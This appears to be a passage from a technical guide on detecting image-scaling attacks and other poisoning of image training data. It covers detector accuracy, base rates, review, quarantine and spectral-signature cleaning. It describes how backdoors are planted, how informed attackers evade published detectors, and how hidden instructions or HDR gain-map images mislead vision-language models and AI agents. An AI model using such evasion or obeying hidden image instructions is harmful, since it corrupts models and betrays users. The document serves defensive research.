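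The reference images should also resemble the collection, because harmless patterns produce peaks too. Quiring and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which the bars of a car's radiator grille produce them. JPEG compression can also produce peaks, because it processes an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels, and faint block edges can repeat at that interval. In an 896×896 image, an 8-pixel pattern has its peaks at multiples of 896 / 8 = 112. These include every multiple of 224, so all 15 positions that the scan checks could be brighter than usual in a clean file. This coincidence is rare in ImageNet, where photographs come in many sizes, but it could affect every image in a collection where all of them are 896×896.

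AI-generated pictures can also contain spectral peaks. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025), a study of how detectors recognise synthetic images, notes that each image generator leaves peaks at its own positions. It also examines real photographs that had only been passed through Stable Diffusion 3.5, and removes peaks that belong to a pattern repeating every 16 pixels. In an 896×896 image, those peaks would lie at multiples of 56, which again include every multiple of 224. If a collection contains generated or AI-edited pictures, the clean reference set should contain them too.

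Each configuration needs its own threshold because the scores depend on the scaling ratio. Six separate tests that each flag 1% of clean images can together flag up to 6%, so a team that wants 1% overall should allow each test about 0.17%. Setting such a strict threshold reliably takes several thousand clean images, because only one or two in 1,000 would score above it.

### What the 2023 evaluation found

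Quiring and colleagues began with 1,000 random pairs of source and target images from ImageNet, with varying scaling ratios. They attacked the three algorithms named earlier, in the same seven combinations of algorithm and library, and kept only attacks that worked and were hard to notice. This left 585 attack images for each combination, and they added 585 clean ones. They used half of the images to set the thresholds at 1% false positives and the other half to test them.

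To test small triggers, they hid a black square in the lower-left corner of the same 585 source images. They also tested a faint overlay, with the hidden picture at only 30% opacity. The overlay resembles the clean-label attack described earlier, where a dog is blended into pictures of cats.

The table gives each method's average accuracy, the share of all test images it classified correctly. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would give 50%.

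| Method | Whole picture replaced | Faint overlay | Small trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 99.73% | 80.98% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.90% | 99.71% | 89.81% |
| Median clean filter, compared with SSIM | 99.80% | 93.47% | 50.15% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compared with PSNR | 98.54% | 60% or less | 49.68% |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 96.54% | 60% or less | 76.38% |
| Patch-clean filter | 49.95% | 60% or less | 75.72% |

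Attacks that replace the whole picture are easy to detect. Peak distance missed no attacks and raised no false alarms, and several other methods came close. The median filter did better with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, than with PSNR, which reached 94.30%. Shrinking and enlarging the image worked better with PSNR than with SSIM, which reached only 76.21%. A team should therefore use a method and measure that have been tested together.

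The methods differ more clearly on the faint overlay. At 30% opacity, every change is 30% as large as before, which raises the PSNR by about 10.5 dB. The repaired grey image would score 25.5 dB instead of 15.1, much closer to what a clean photograph might score. The peaks also weaken, but they stay in place and remain the brightest points nearby.

The figures for small triggers look better than they are. Accuracy counts clean images too, and with a threshold at 1% false positives, nearly all of those are correct by design. With equal numbers of clean and attack images,

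accuracy = (hit rate + 100% − false positive rate) / 2.

Peak spectrum had a false positive rate of 1.07%, so its accuracy of 89.81% means it caught about 81% of the hidden triggers. Peak distance caught about 63%, and the two patch methods caught 53% to 54%. Quiring and colleagues write that the spatial methods catch at least three out of four of these attacks, and they label the accuracy figures "detection rate" in their conference slides, but by the formula the patch methods catch only a little more than half. The remaining methods in the study had close to 50% accuracy for small triggers, so they caught almost none.

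The best method for detecting triggers depends on the scaling algorithm. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the targeted patch method was slightly more accurate than peak spectrum, at 86.18% against 84.81%. With bicubic scaling in OpenCV, the patch method fell to 56.48%, while peak spectrum rose to 93.52%. Bicubic scaling uses a wider kernel, which forces the attacker to change more pixels. This strengthens the peaks that peak spectrum detects, but it also gives the patch method's filter more pixels to repair, which makes its comparison less clear.

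Detection also depends on the trigger. Peak spectrum reached 93.03% for a 305-pixel black circle, which was larger than the square, but only 78.77% for a rainbow-coloured square, whose mixed colours produce weaker peaks. Tuning the detector on a different trigger instead of the same one made almost no difference, which helps defenders because they don't know what the attacker has hidden.

Quiring and colleagues also combined methods. For whole-picture attacks, a majority vote among four methods made no mistakes. For triggers, the gain was small. Flagging an image if either peak spectrum or the targeted patch method flagged it caught 86% of the attacks at 2% false positives, an accuracy of 92.00%. Peak spectrum alone reached 91.76% when its threshold allowed a similar number of false alarms. A majority vote among three methods raised no false alarms in the test but caught only 70% of the attacks.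 A stronger reason to combine methods is that an adaptive attacker can hide the peaks more easily than the changed pixels.

A first scan can use peak distance and the median clean filter to detect attacks on the whole picture, and peak spectrum to detect triggers. The targeted patch method is worth adding if users are likely to shrink the images with nearest-neighbour or bilinear scaling.

### Why earlier detectors fell short

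Xiao and colleagues suggested two checks when they introduced the attack in 2019. Both shrink the image, enlarge it again, and compare the result with the original using summaries rather than individual pixels. The first counts how many pixels have each of the 256 brightness levels. The second computes, for each level, the average distance of its pixels from the centre of the image.

Quiring and Rieck tested both in 2020. At a 1% false positive rate, the brightness count caught 94.5% of the images with a faint overlay, and the distance measure caught 48.2%. Neither reliably detected hidden triggers, because a small square barely affects a summary of the whole image. In the 2023 comparison, the brightness count was still 98.85% accurate when the attack replaced the whole picture, while the distance measure was only 55.88% accurate. However, two entirely different pictures can have the same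 number of pixels at each brightness level, and an attacker can deliberately create such a match.

*Decamouflage*, which appeared in 2020, uses three detectors that vote on each image. The first shrinks the image and enlarges it again. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest in its neighbourhood, which tends to bring out the hidden picture. The third counts the bright points in the middle part of the image's spectrum and flags the image if there are two or more. In the paper's own tests, the combination was 99.9% accurate when the defender knew the attack method and 99.8% accurate when the defender didn't. The version published in 2021 reports 99.9% and 98.5% for the same two cases.

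These tests covered only attacks that replace the whole picture, so they provide no evidence about triggers. The darkest-pixel filter also treats every pixel alike, although a defender knows which pixels the scaling step reads. It reached at most 85.15% in the 2023 comparison, even for whole-picture attacks.

In the developers' tests of the peak count, 99.3% of clean images had a single bright point and 98.2% of attack images had more than one. In the 2023 comparison, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Quiring and colleagues blame natural patterns such as the radiator grille, which give clean images extra peaks. The method ignores where the peaks lie, so it can't distinguish peaks caused by these patterns from those caused by an attack.

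That explanation fits only part of the evidence. Natural patterns should cause false alarms, but the peak count had a reported false positive rate of 0% and an accuracy of 50%, which means it flagged no images. This may be because it examines only a limited area around the centre of the spectrum and would miss peaks further out, a possibility Quiring and colleagues don't discuss. Natural patterns do explain the result of an improved version, for which they chose the threshold from the data. To keep false alarms near 1%, the threshold had to be high enough to let clean images with several peaks pass, and many attack images passed too. The improved version's accuracy was 76.72%, which means it detected about 55% of the attack images.

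### Newer work

No evaluation published from 2024 to early October 2026 appears to replace the 2023 figures. Recent detectors target related attacks on vision-language models, and their results don't apply here.

The closest tool to a scanner for image-scaling attacks is ScaleGuard, which Zhao and colleagues designed to detect generated pictures containing instructions that become readable after shrinking. It checks whether an image's meaning stays the same at several sizes. In their tests, it lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the clean comparison images. But their attack generates a new picture around the hidden text rather than planting pixels in an existing photograph. They consider image-scaling attacks related to their own but not directly comparable.

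*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Fourier spectrum. Its detector measures how much of an image's energy lies in fine detail and how evenly the spectrum is spread, and it also checks the model's internal response to the image. It targets faint disturbances that make a model ignore its safety rules or follow hidden instructions. The two spectrum measures summarise the whole image and don't use the positions where a scaling attack must leave its peaks. The 2023 frequency methods were better than the earlier peak count because they used those positions.

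## How far to trust a scan, and what to do with a flagged image

When a scan covers a large collection, most of the files it flags will be clean, even if the detector is good. Altered images are so rare that a small error rate on clean images produces far more flags than the attack does. A flag is therefore a reason to examine that file, but on its own it is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole.

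### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an attacker has hidden a small trigger in 100 images of a collection of a million. That share, 0.01%, is realistic. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found it enough to backdoor CLIP, and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reported a success rate close to 100% at the same share.

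In the 2023 comparison by Quiring and colleagues, peak spectrum was the best single method for detecting hidden triggers. It caught about 81% of tampered images and wrongly flagged 1.07% of clean ones, for an accuracy of about 90%. At those rates, scanning the collection of a million images would give the following result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 81 | 19 | 100 |
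| Clean | 10,699 | 989,201 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,780 | 989,220 | 1,000,000 |

Only one flagged image in 133 is altered. Someone who reads "90% accurate" and concludes that a flagged image is probably an attack commits the base-rate fallacy by ignoring how rare altered images are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists this fallacy among ten common mistakes in security research. Its example is a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. If there are 100 harmless items for every attack, that detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

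The paper recommends reporting precision (the share of flags that are correct) alongside recall (the hit rate). Here precision is 0.75% and recall is 81%. Accuracy is nearly useless at this base rate, because a program that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate on the same collection.

A false positive rate near 1% is ordinary for security tools. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors for network intrusions still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in a hundred, and that only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand. For half the flags in the example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 12,000.

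The list is still useful. Altered images are 75 times as common on it as in the whole collection, so a reviewer who checks the list, about 1% of the files, can see 81% of the altered ones. A team that has no time for a review can drop every image on the list, which lowers the share of altered images from 0.01% to about 0.002%, but that may still be too high. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* reports an attack that poisoned 15 of 15 million images and succeeded 20% of the time. If someone had hidden those 15 alterations with image scaling, the same scan would catch about 12 of them on average, along with some 160,000 false alarms.

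### How well anyone knows the error rates

The figure of 10,700 false alarms is imprecise. Quiring and colleagues tested only about 292 clean images, so a false positive rate of 1.07% amounts to about three false alarms. A standard 95% confidence interval for three in 292 runs from roughly 0.2% to 3%, or from 2,000 to 30,000 false alarms in a million images.

Several methods raised no false alarms at all in that comparison, including peak distance when the attacker had replaced the whole picture. But a true rate of 1% would also produce none in 292 images about one time in twenty, since 0.99²⁹² ≈ 0.053. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the usual rule of thumb, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at

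3 / n

when n cases have produced no events. For 292 images, this is 1.03%. A detector with a perfect record in the test could thus still raise 10,000 false alarms in a million images. Repeating the test for seven combinations of algorithm and library did little to narrow this down, because the clean images were the same each time. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 clean images without a single false alarm.

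Every extra configuration also adds false alarms. A publisher who runs peak spectrum for six output sizes without tightening the thresholds could get up to 64,000 false alarms per million clean images, though fewer if the same photographs are flagged at several sizes.

Extra methods can also add false alarms, sometimes for very little gain. Quiring and colleagues tested several methods for detecting hidden triggers, flagging an image whenever at least one method did. Going from three methods to four raised the hit rate from 86.49% to 87.08% and the false positive rate from 3.17% to 4.88%. In the example, this means 17,000 more false alarms for less than one more altered image caught. When the four methods decided by majority vote, they caught 72.70% of the attacks and raised no false alarms in the test. A team that can review only a few hundred files might prefer the majority vote, although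 zero false alarms in 292 images does not rule out many in a much larger dataset.

### Confirming a flag

Someone has to check the flagged files, and viewing them at full size works badly. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) surveyed people who worked in or studied computing, most of them students. Of 129 responses, 78 met the study's requirements. Participants averaged 3.29 years of experience in computer science and less than half a year in industry, and about one in five had heard of image-scaling attacks or something similar.

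The participants had to work out why a neural network performed poorly on photographs of cats and dogs. They received a description of the network and some of its training images, each containing a hidden picture. The researchers had deliberately paired contrasting pictures, so the attack left more visible dots than a careful attacker would accept.

Most participants blamed the training images, but seldom for the right reason. Some wrote that the dogs had too many cat features, and others said the sample was biased. Five mentioned noise in the images, and only two said that someone had tampered with them. When the researchers asked later, almost half claimed to have considered an attack.

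The researchers then explained how the attack works and what traces it leaves, and showed the participants seven more images, three of them altered. On average, 57.29% of participants marked an altered image as attacked, and 37.11% marked a clean image as attacked. People who had just learned about the attack found more of the altered images than those who already knew of it, but also wrongly marked more of the clean ones.

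The survey was small, and its quiz had only seven images. If its rates are accurate, though, reviewing flagged images by eye would be almost pointless. Of the 10,780 flagged files in the example, reviewers would mark 46 altered images and about 3,970 clean ones. Precision would rise from 0.75% to just over 1%, and the other 35 altered images would go back into the dataset. Small triggers would probably be even harder to see than the whole hidden pictures in the survey.

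A reviewer should shrink the flagged file twice, once with the vulnerable configuration and once with a robust method such as area scaling, and compare the results. If the file is an attack image, the vulnerable version shows the attacker's content and the robust one shows the original picture. The patch-clean filter that Quiring and colleagues designed makes a similar comparison automatically.

If a face, an object or a black square appears in one version but not the other, someone has altered the file. The two versions of a clean photograph show the same picture, although the one made with the vulnerable method often looks rougher. Fine, regular textures need care, because a vulnerable method can turn them into stripes that are absent from the robust version. These textures also cause peaks in the spectrum, so they will be common among the false alarms.

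Faint overlays are harder to judge. The reviewer can subtract one version from the other and brighten the difference. If the result is still unclear, the reviewer should treat the file as unresolved. If a frequency method flagged the image, it identified only the output size, so the reviewer has to try each vulnerable algorithm and library at that size.

A program can produce these pairs and put those with the largest local differences first. At five seconds per pair, one person could get through all 10,780 in about 15 hours. Neither study measured how reliably people judge such pairs, so it makes sense to mix in some known attack images and see how many the reviewers find.

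Veterinary researchers also use two-stage testing. In *Occurrence and spread of influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection in Norwegian pig herds*, every positive result led to a second, different test. The second test raised herd-level specificity, the share of uninfected herds correctly cleared, to almost 100%.

### From one image to the whole dataset

Whether someone altered a particular image and whether someone altered the dataset are different questions. One confirmed image answers both, because a dataset that contains an altered file is an altered dataset. An unconfirmed flag answers neither. If the false positive rate is f, the chance that a clean collection of n images produces at least one flag is

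1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1.07%, this chance reaches 50% at 65 images, and at 1,000 images a flag is practically certain. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle*, a study from Cameroon, describes the same effect in herds. The more animals a vet tests, the more likely a healthy herd is to produce a positive result.

The total number of flags doesn't help much either. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which deals with a parasitic disease, gives the expected number of positive results as

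m = N · [a + (b − a) · p],

where N is the number of tests, a the false positive rate, b the hit rate and p the share of true cases. For the million images, m is 10,780 if the attacker has altered 100 of them and 10,700 if nobody has altered any. Chance alone moves the count by about 100 in either direction. The uncertainty in a is worse. A team that estimates the false positive rate from 1,000 clean images can easily be off by 0.3 percentage points, which is 3,000 flags.

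Confirmed images are another matter, and here the dataset question is the easier one. Suppose the scan and the review together catch each altered image with probability 0.8. If three images are altered and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is

0.2 · 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

So the team has a 99.2% chance of learning that somebody altered the dataset, but only about a 51% chance of finding all three files. If only one image were altered, the team would miss the tampering 20% of the time.

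This works only if the team scans every image. A random sample of 10,000 from the million images would contain one altered file on average, and a scan with an 81% hit rate would find none about 44% of the time.

A scan that ends without a confirmed image makes a large attack of the tested kind unlikely, provided the attack targeted one of the tested configurations and the detector's misses were independent. It does not prove that the dataset is clean. Independence is doubtful because even a careless attacker will tend to hide the same trigger in every file. Suppose the detector averages 80% because it always catches four types of trigger and never catches a fifth. A set of images with the same trigger then goes entirely unnoticed 20% of the time, whether it has three images or three hundred. If misses were independent, three images would all go unnoticed only 0.8% of the time. The 2023 results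 suggest that detection does depend on the trigger, since peak spectrum did clearly worse on a rainbow-coloured square than on a black circle.

A confirmed image does not prove who was responsible, or that anyone meant harm. Huang and colleagues found a backdoor in CC3M that nobody seems to have planted deliberately, and a popular open-source model had learned it. A second picture that appears only when an image is shrunk is unlikely to be an accident, but the image could be a researcher's test file that ended up in a public collection.

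### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker can break the independence completely. Someone who has found a way past the detector can use the same method on every file, and altering more images then no longer makes detection more likely.

Quiring and colleagues published their detectors, so they had to assume that attackers would study them. In their tests, an informed attacker could evade both frequency methods. The strongest evasion lowered peak spectrum's average accuracy from 99.85% to 33.37% when the attacker replaced the whole picture, and from 87.05% to 33.06% for small triggers. Guessing would score higher than 33% if attack and clean images were equally common, so these tests must have contained more attack images than clean ones. If two thirds were attack images, a detector that missed every attack would score about 33%. Quiring and colleagues remark that a defender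 could get 66.63% by inverting the threshold, but if the original threshold passes about 99% of clean images, the inverted one flags about 99% of them.

Evading detection weakens the attack when the attacker replaces the whole picture. The images lost brightness and contrast, and at the strongest setting the share of attacks that still fooled the network fell from 100% to 72.63%. For small triggers, evasion had almost no effect, with a success rate of about 77% before and after. An informed attacker can therefore evade the method that catches the most hidden triggers with little loss. Evading peak distance also weakened the attack very little, whether the attacker replaced the whole picture or used a small trigger.

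Quiring and colleagues argue that the spatial methods hold up when they compare whole images. One method shrinks the image and enlarges it again. Enlarging uses every pixel of the shrunken image, usually several times, so a hidden picture revealed by shrinking will remain. They checked the code of OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow and found that all three enlarge images this way. The other method relies on the repair filters, which had withstood adaptive attacks in the 2020 tests. These are good arguments, but the 2023 study does not test them with a new attack on the spatial methods.

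The argument does not extend to small triggers. Whole-image comparison misses them, and the patch-based versions may have their own weakness, which Quiring and colleagues left for later work. The study therefore doesn't show that any detector catches small triggers from an informed attacker, and the 81% hit rate applies only to attackers who haven't adapted.

They advise combining the two approaches, so that an attacker who evades the frequency test still has to pass the spatial one. For whole pictures, this gives good protection with little overhead. For triggers, it mainly makes the attacker's work harder. Even so, defenders can learn more from this study than from many others. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* calls testing against adversaries mandatory in security research, but found that more than half of the 30 papers it reviewed made at least partly inadequate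 assumptions about the attacker.

### A check at the time of use

A system can also examine each image just before its model reads it, as ScaleGuard does. Zhao and colleagues built this detector for generated pictures with hidden instructions. It compares a 512-pixel view of the image with nine smaller views, made at three sizes with three scaling algorithms, and rejects the image if text missing from the large view appears consistently in the small ones.

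Zhao and colleagues first tried simpler defences on 100 attack images. Area scaling, which blocks ordinary image-scaling attacks, made little difference: the attack succeeded 68% of the time without it and 67% with it. Their attack places text in broad patterns of light and dark, which survive averaging, so it doesn't rely on skipped pixels.

ScaleGuard did better. The researchers tuned it on 30 of the 100 images and tested it on the other 70, where it cut the number of successful attacks from 43 to 17. They then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of adaptation. On 40 new images, the attack succeeded 17 times (42.5%) without ScaleGuard and 6 times (15.0%) with it. The share of attack images that ScaleGuard rejected fell from 40% to 27.5%, so adapting helped the attacker somewhat, and more rounds might help further.

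ScaleGuard rejected none of the clean images in either test. The larger test had only 70, so by the rule of three the true rejection rate could be as high as 4.3%, and Zhao and colleagues say the result is no guarantee. When they used a stricter rule for counting hidden text as recovered by a model, the success rate fell from 15.7% to 5.7% without adaptation and from 17.5% to 7.5% with it. The second difference is small enough to be due to chance.

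The detector examines ten views of every image, and the paper doesn't report how long that takes. It also checks only for text, so it would miss a hidden face or a black square in a training set. It is suited to screening images from strangers before a running system reads them, where area scaling alone may give a false sense of security.

### Responding to a flagged image

The scan must run before any repair or shrinking step that would overwrite the evidence. If the pipeline already includes such a step, the team should run it on copies and keep the originals in storage that the pipeline can't write to.

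Flagged files should go into quarantine, where no training run can use them, together with their labels or captions. Deleting them would destroy the evidence. For each file, the team should record:

- its SHA-256 hash
- the method, configuration and score behind the flag
- where the file came from and when it arrived

The next step is to compare the two shrunken versions, as described above. Files that turn out to be clean can return to the dataset, and unresolved ones can stay out, since leaving them out will hardly affect a large dataset.

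Once a reviewer has confirmed that an image was altered, its source and upload time become the most useful leads. Suppose all 100 altered images came from one supplier, who delivered 1,000 files in total. Scanning only those files with the same detector would give 81 hits and about ten false alarms. Almost nine in ten flags would be correct, because altered images make up 10% of the supplier's files, a larger share than in the whole dataset. With so few files, the team can also compare the shrunken versions of every one and find most of the 19 altered images that the detector missed. The team should also check other files that arrived through the same account, web domain or batch, and it should not accuse anyone until it has ruled out an innocent explanation.

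People who have already downloaded the dataset need to know early, even if the investigation is unfinished. A useful notice gives the hashes of the confirmed files, so users can find them, and the scaling configurations that reveal the hidden content, so users can judge whether their own pipelines were exposed. Hashes won't match re-encoded copies, so a list of original file names or addresses also helps. The notice should also mention any wrong labels, because robust scaling doesn't correct those.

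The corrected dataset should have a new version number and a new signed list of hashes. If the photographer or supplier still has the untouched original, the publisher can scan it and then restore it. Otherwise, removing the file is better. The repaired pixels in a filtered copy are estimates, even though the copy may look fine, and a publisher who includes one should disclose this. The publisher should also keep a record of what it removed and why.

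To decide whether to retrain a model, the team can shrink the confirmed files exactly as the training run did and see what the model received. If the result is the original picture with a correct label, the hidden content never reached the model, and there is little reason to retrain. If it shows the attacker's picture, removing the files from the dataset won't remove what the model has learned from them.

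Good accuracy on clean images is no reason to skip retraining. In one experiment, Quiring and colleagues trained a finished VGG19 network further on 2,000 clean images and 350 with hidden triggers. The attacker's label then appeared among the network's top five predictions for about 76% of the test images with the trigger. For clean images, the correct label was in the top five 93.48% of the time, down from 95.70%, a drop that few teams would see as a sign of sabotage.

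If the confirmed files reveal a trigger, the team can add it to some clean images and count how often the model switches to the attacker's label. Frequent switching means the model has a backdoor and should be out of service until the team retrains it without the altered files. A low count is reassuring only for that trigger, since the attacker may have used others. For a model that makes medical or safety decisions, retraining is the safer choice whenever the model was trained on the attacker's picture.

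Prevention should stay on throughout, including during retraining. In the example, the scan misses 19 altered images, but robust scaling can still keep their hidden triggers out of the new model.

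## How to look for tampering that does not depend on scaling

A scan for image-scaling attacks checks for traces of only one technique. When it finds nothing, an attacker may still have stamped a visible trigger on some images, spread a faint disturbance across them, changed their labels or captions, or made files that show a person one picture but load as another in software. These methods don't rely on shrinking, so they leave none of the peaks or planted pixels that the scan measures. Comparing two shrunken versions of a file doesn't help either, because a trigger such as a yellow square on a traffic sign appears in both.

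Faint changes to training images can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) changed the pixels of German traffic-sign photographs by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. A network trained on the altered photographs recognised only 10.6% of ordinary signs, down from 99.90%. With a limit of 4 levels, the changes were barely visible, but accuracy still fell to 52.10%. This attack makes a model generally inaccurate instead of planting a backdoor, and it works only if almost the whole training set is altered. When 5% of the images were clean, accuracy stayed above 90%.

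Changing a label leaves the pixels untouched, so a check has to compare the image with its label. One way is to use a model to find the most similar images and compare their labels. A frog labelled "truck" stands out if its nearest neighbours are all labelled "frog", but the check weakens if the attacker has also changed many of the neighbours' labels. For captions, LAION used CLIP to score how well each image fit its text and dropped the poor matches (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*). LAION meant this as a quality filter, but it would also remove some careless tampering.

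### Files that viewers and programs decode differently

Many phones save a photograph as an ordinary picture plus a gain map, an extra layer that controls how a high-dynamic-range (HDR) screen brightens each part of the picture. Older software reads only the ordinary picture. Normally the scene is the same with or without the gain map.

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (November 2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues put two unrelated colour pictures into a single JPEG file. A person with an HDR screen sees one, and most software reads the other. The researchers gave six commercial moderation services and nine vision-language models 100 files whose HDR version was sexual imagery, and none of the 15 systems flagged any of them. Five AI agents that carried out tasks based on such images followed the hidden version in at least 95% of cases.

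A training pipeline that reads only the ordinary picture would have the same weakness, although Shen and colleagues did not test training data. A reviewer with an HDR screen could approve a picture of a cat while the model trains on a picture of a dog. An integrity hash covers the whole file, so it matches no matter which version the reviewer sees.

The paper also describes a check that compares the two versions after removing the brightness differences that HDR normally causes, and scores the file by the place where they differ most. It flagged all 600 test files and one of 134 original camera photographs. With so few photographs, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 4%. The researchers also made 100 files designed to evade the check, with only a few characters of text changed, and it missed one.

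A team can also discard the gain map when a file arrives and show reviewers the same pixels that the model will receive. This also helps against an earlier attack that used transparency to make people and software see different images. But discarding the gain map prevents an attack without detecting it, and it destroys the evidence, so the team has to do the comparison first, on the original file.

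### Scoring images by what a model has learned

Visible triggers and faint disturbances are hard to recognise in the pixels because nobody knows what to look for. One family of methods instead examines a trained model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images before it picks their labels. Images that the network treats alike have similar lists.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network with a backdoor must represent the trigger strongly, because the trigger alone is enough to decide the label. Among the training images labelled "cat", those with the trigger should therefore lie apart from the real cats. The method has five steps:

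1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. For each class, compute the representation R(xᵢ) of every image and their average, R̂.
3. Find v, the direction in which the representations in that class vary most.
4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the 1.5 · k images with the highest scores from each class, where k is an upper limit on the number of altered images, and train again.

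The dot product in the formula measures how far an image lies from the average along the direction v, and the score is the square of that distance.

Suppose a class has ten images, two of them altered, and the network represents each image with only two numbers. The average is (5, 3).

| Images | Representation | Difference from the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean | (4, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
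| Four clean | (4, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Two altered | (9, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 40 for the first number (8 · 1 + 2 · 16) and 8 for the second. The main direction is therefore v = (1, 0), and only the first number counts. With k = 2, the method removes three images, including both altered images and one clean image.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with small triggers, some only a single pixel. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the method removed every altered image. In the worst run, it left 57 of 250, but the trigger then worked on only 2.0% of test images, down from 74.2% before the cleaning and close to the 1.2% error rate of a network trained without the trigger. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, so the method depends on the network to amplify the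 trigger first.

The list of removed images is weak evidence that anyone tampered with the data. Every class has a main direction, and the method removes the same number of images from each class whether or not it contains an attack, so an untouched dataset would produce a list just as long. With k = 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 are clean. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) remained concerned that nobody had tested whether harmless outliers would fool the method.

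The strength of the variation is more informative than the list. When Tran and colleagues added altered cars to the cat class, the measured variation along the main direction rose from about 1,017 to 1,884. Such a jump would be suspicious, but someone with only the suspect dataset doesn't know what the value was before any tampering.

### When the main direction misses the attack

A small change to the example defeats the method. Suppose half the clean images show animals indoors and half outdoors, and the network represents this difference strongly. Four clean images are now at (4, 7) and four at (4, −1), while the altered ones stay at (9, 3). The average is still (5, 3), but the squared differences in the second number now add up to 8 · 16 = 128, compared with 40 in the first, so the main direction now separates indoors from outdoors. Every clean image scores 16 and the altered images score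 0, so the method removes three clean images and keeps both altered ones.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this can't happen. Let ε be the share of altered images in the class, σ² a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and μ_D and μ_W the average representations of the clean and altered images. The method separates the groups reliably if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

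The condition requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart if 5% of a class is altered, and about 77σ apart if 0.1% is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed with a smaller gap, but the formula shows why rare alterations are hard to find this way. Moderate variety in a class did no harm in the experiments. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and hid cars in it, the method still removed every altered image.

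Other attacks keep the two groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on a class with 100 altered images and gave it the advantage of knowing which class to examine. For most of the tested pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the method flagged were altered, though flagging at random would have caught about 15 altered images. We would expect this result if the altered images were near the average, as in the second version of the example.

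The method can also fail on the mislabelled images it was designed for. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% of the training images altered. After cleaning, one network still classified only 31% of images with a trigger correctly, compared with 86% of images without one. But in two tests where the poisoned images were correctly labelled, the method restored accuracy on images with a trigger to more than 85%. Researchers are still refining it, including for models that read computer code (*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, 2025).

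### Cleaning a dataset from a few verified examples

Anyone using spectral signatures has to guess which group in a class is the attack. A few confirmed cases would remove much of the guesswork. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 images from the suspect dataset that an expert has examined closely: 20 clean images, two from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and two altered ones.

Training a classifier on 22 images would be hopeless, so SAGE doesn't. It uses a network that learned from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. For every other image in the suspect dataset, it then computes how similar the image is to each verified one and takes a weighted vote:

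ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is altered and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ, unrelated to the earlier score of the same name, controls how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

With τ = 13, an image that has a similarity of 0.9 to both altered examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones gets a result of 0.83, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the clean examples is 0.75 instead, the result drops to 0.41 and SAGE keeps it.

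Han and colleagues first tested SAGE against attacks that faintly alter training images but leave their labels correct, to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 altered images in every CIFAR-10 setting, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, which is good by the standards of the field. Against one attack, a competing method called EPIC had to discard about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images to give the same protection, while SAGE discarded about 900.

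In these tests, one image in a hundred was altered. SAGE wrongly removed about 0.5% to 1% of the clean images, so with 100 altered images in a million, false alarms would again far outnumber real finds. It also did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 altered images. The attack succeeded there in two of 20 trials, down from six.

Backdoors were harder for SAGE, which reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoor attacks from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Older detectors that rely on representations did worse on three of the four. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poison, left those three attacks with success rates of 89% to 94%.

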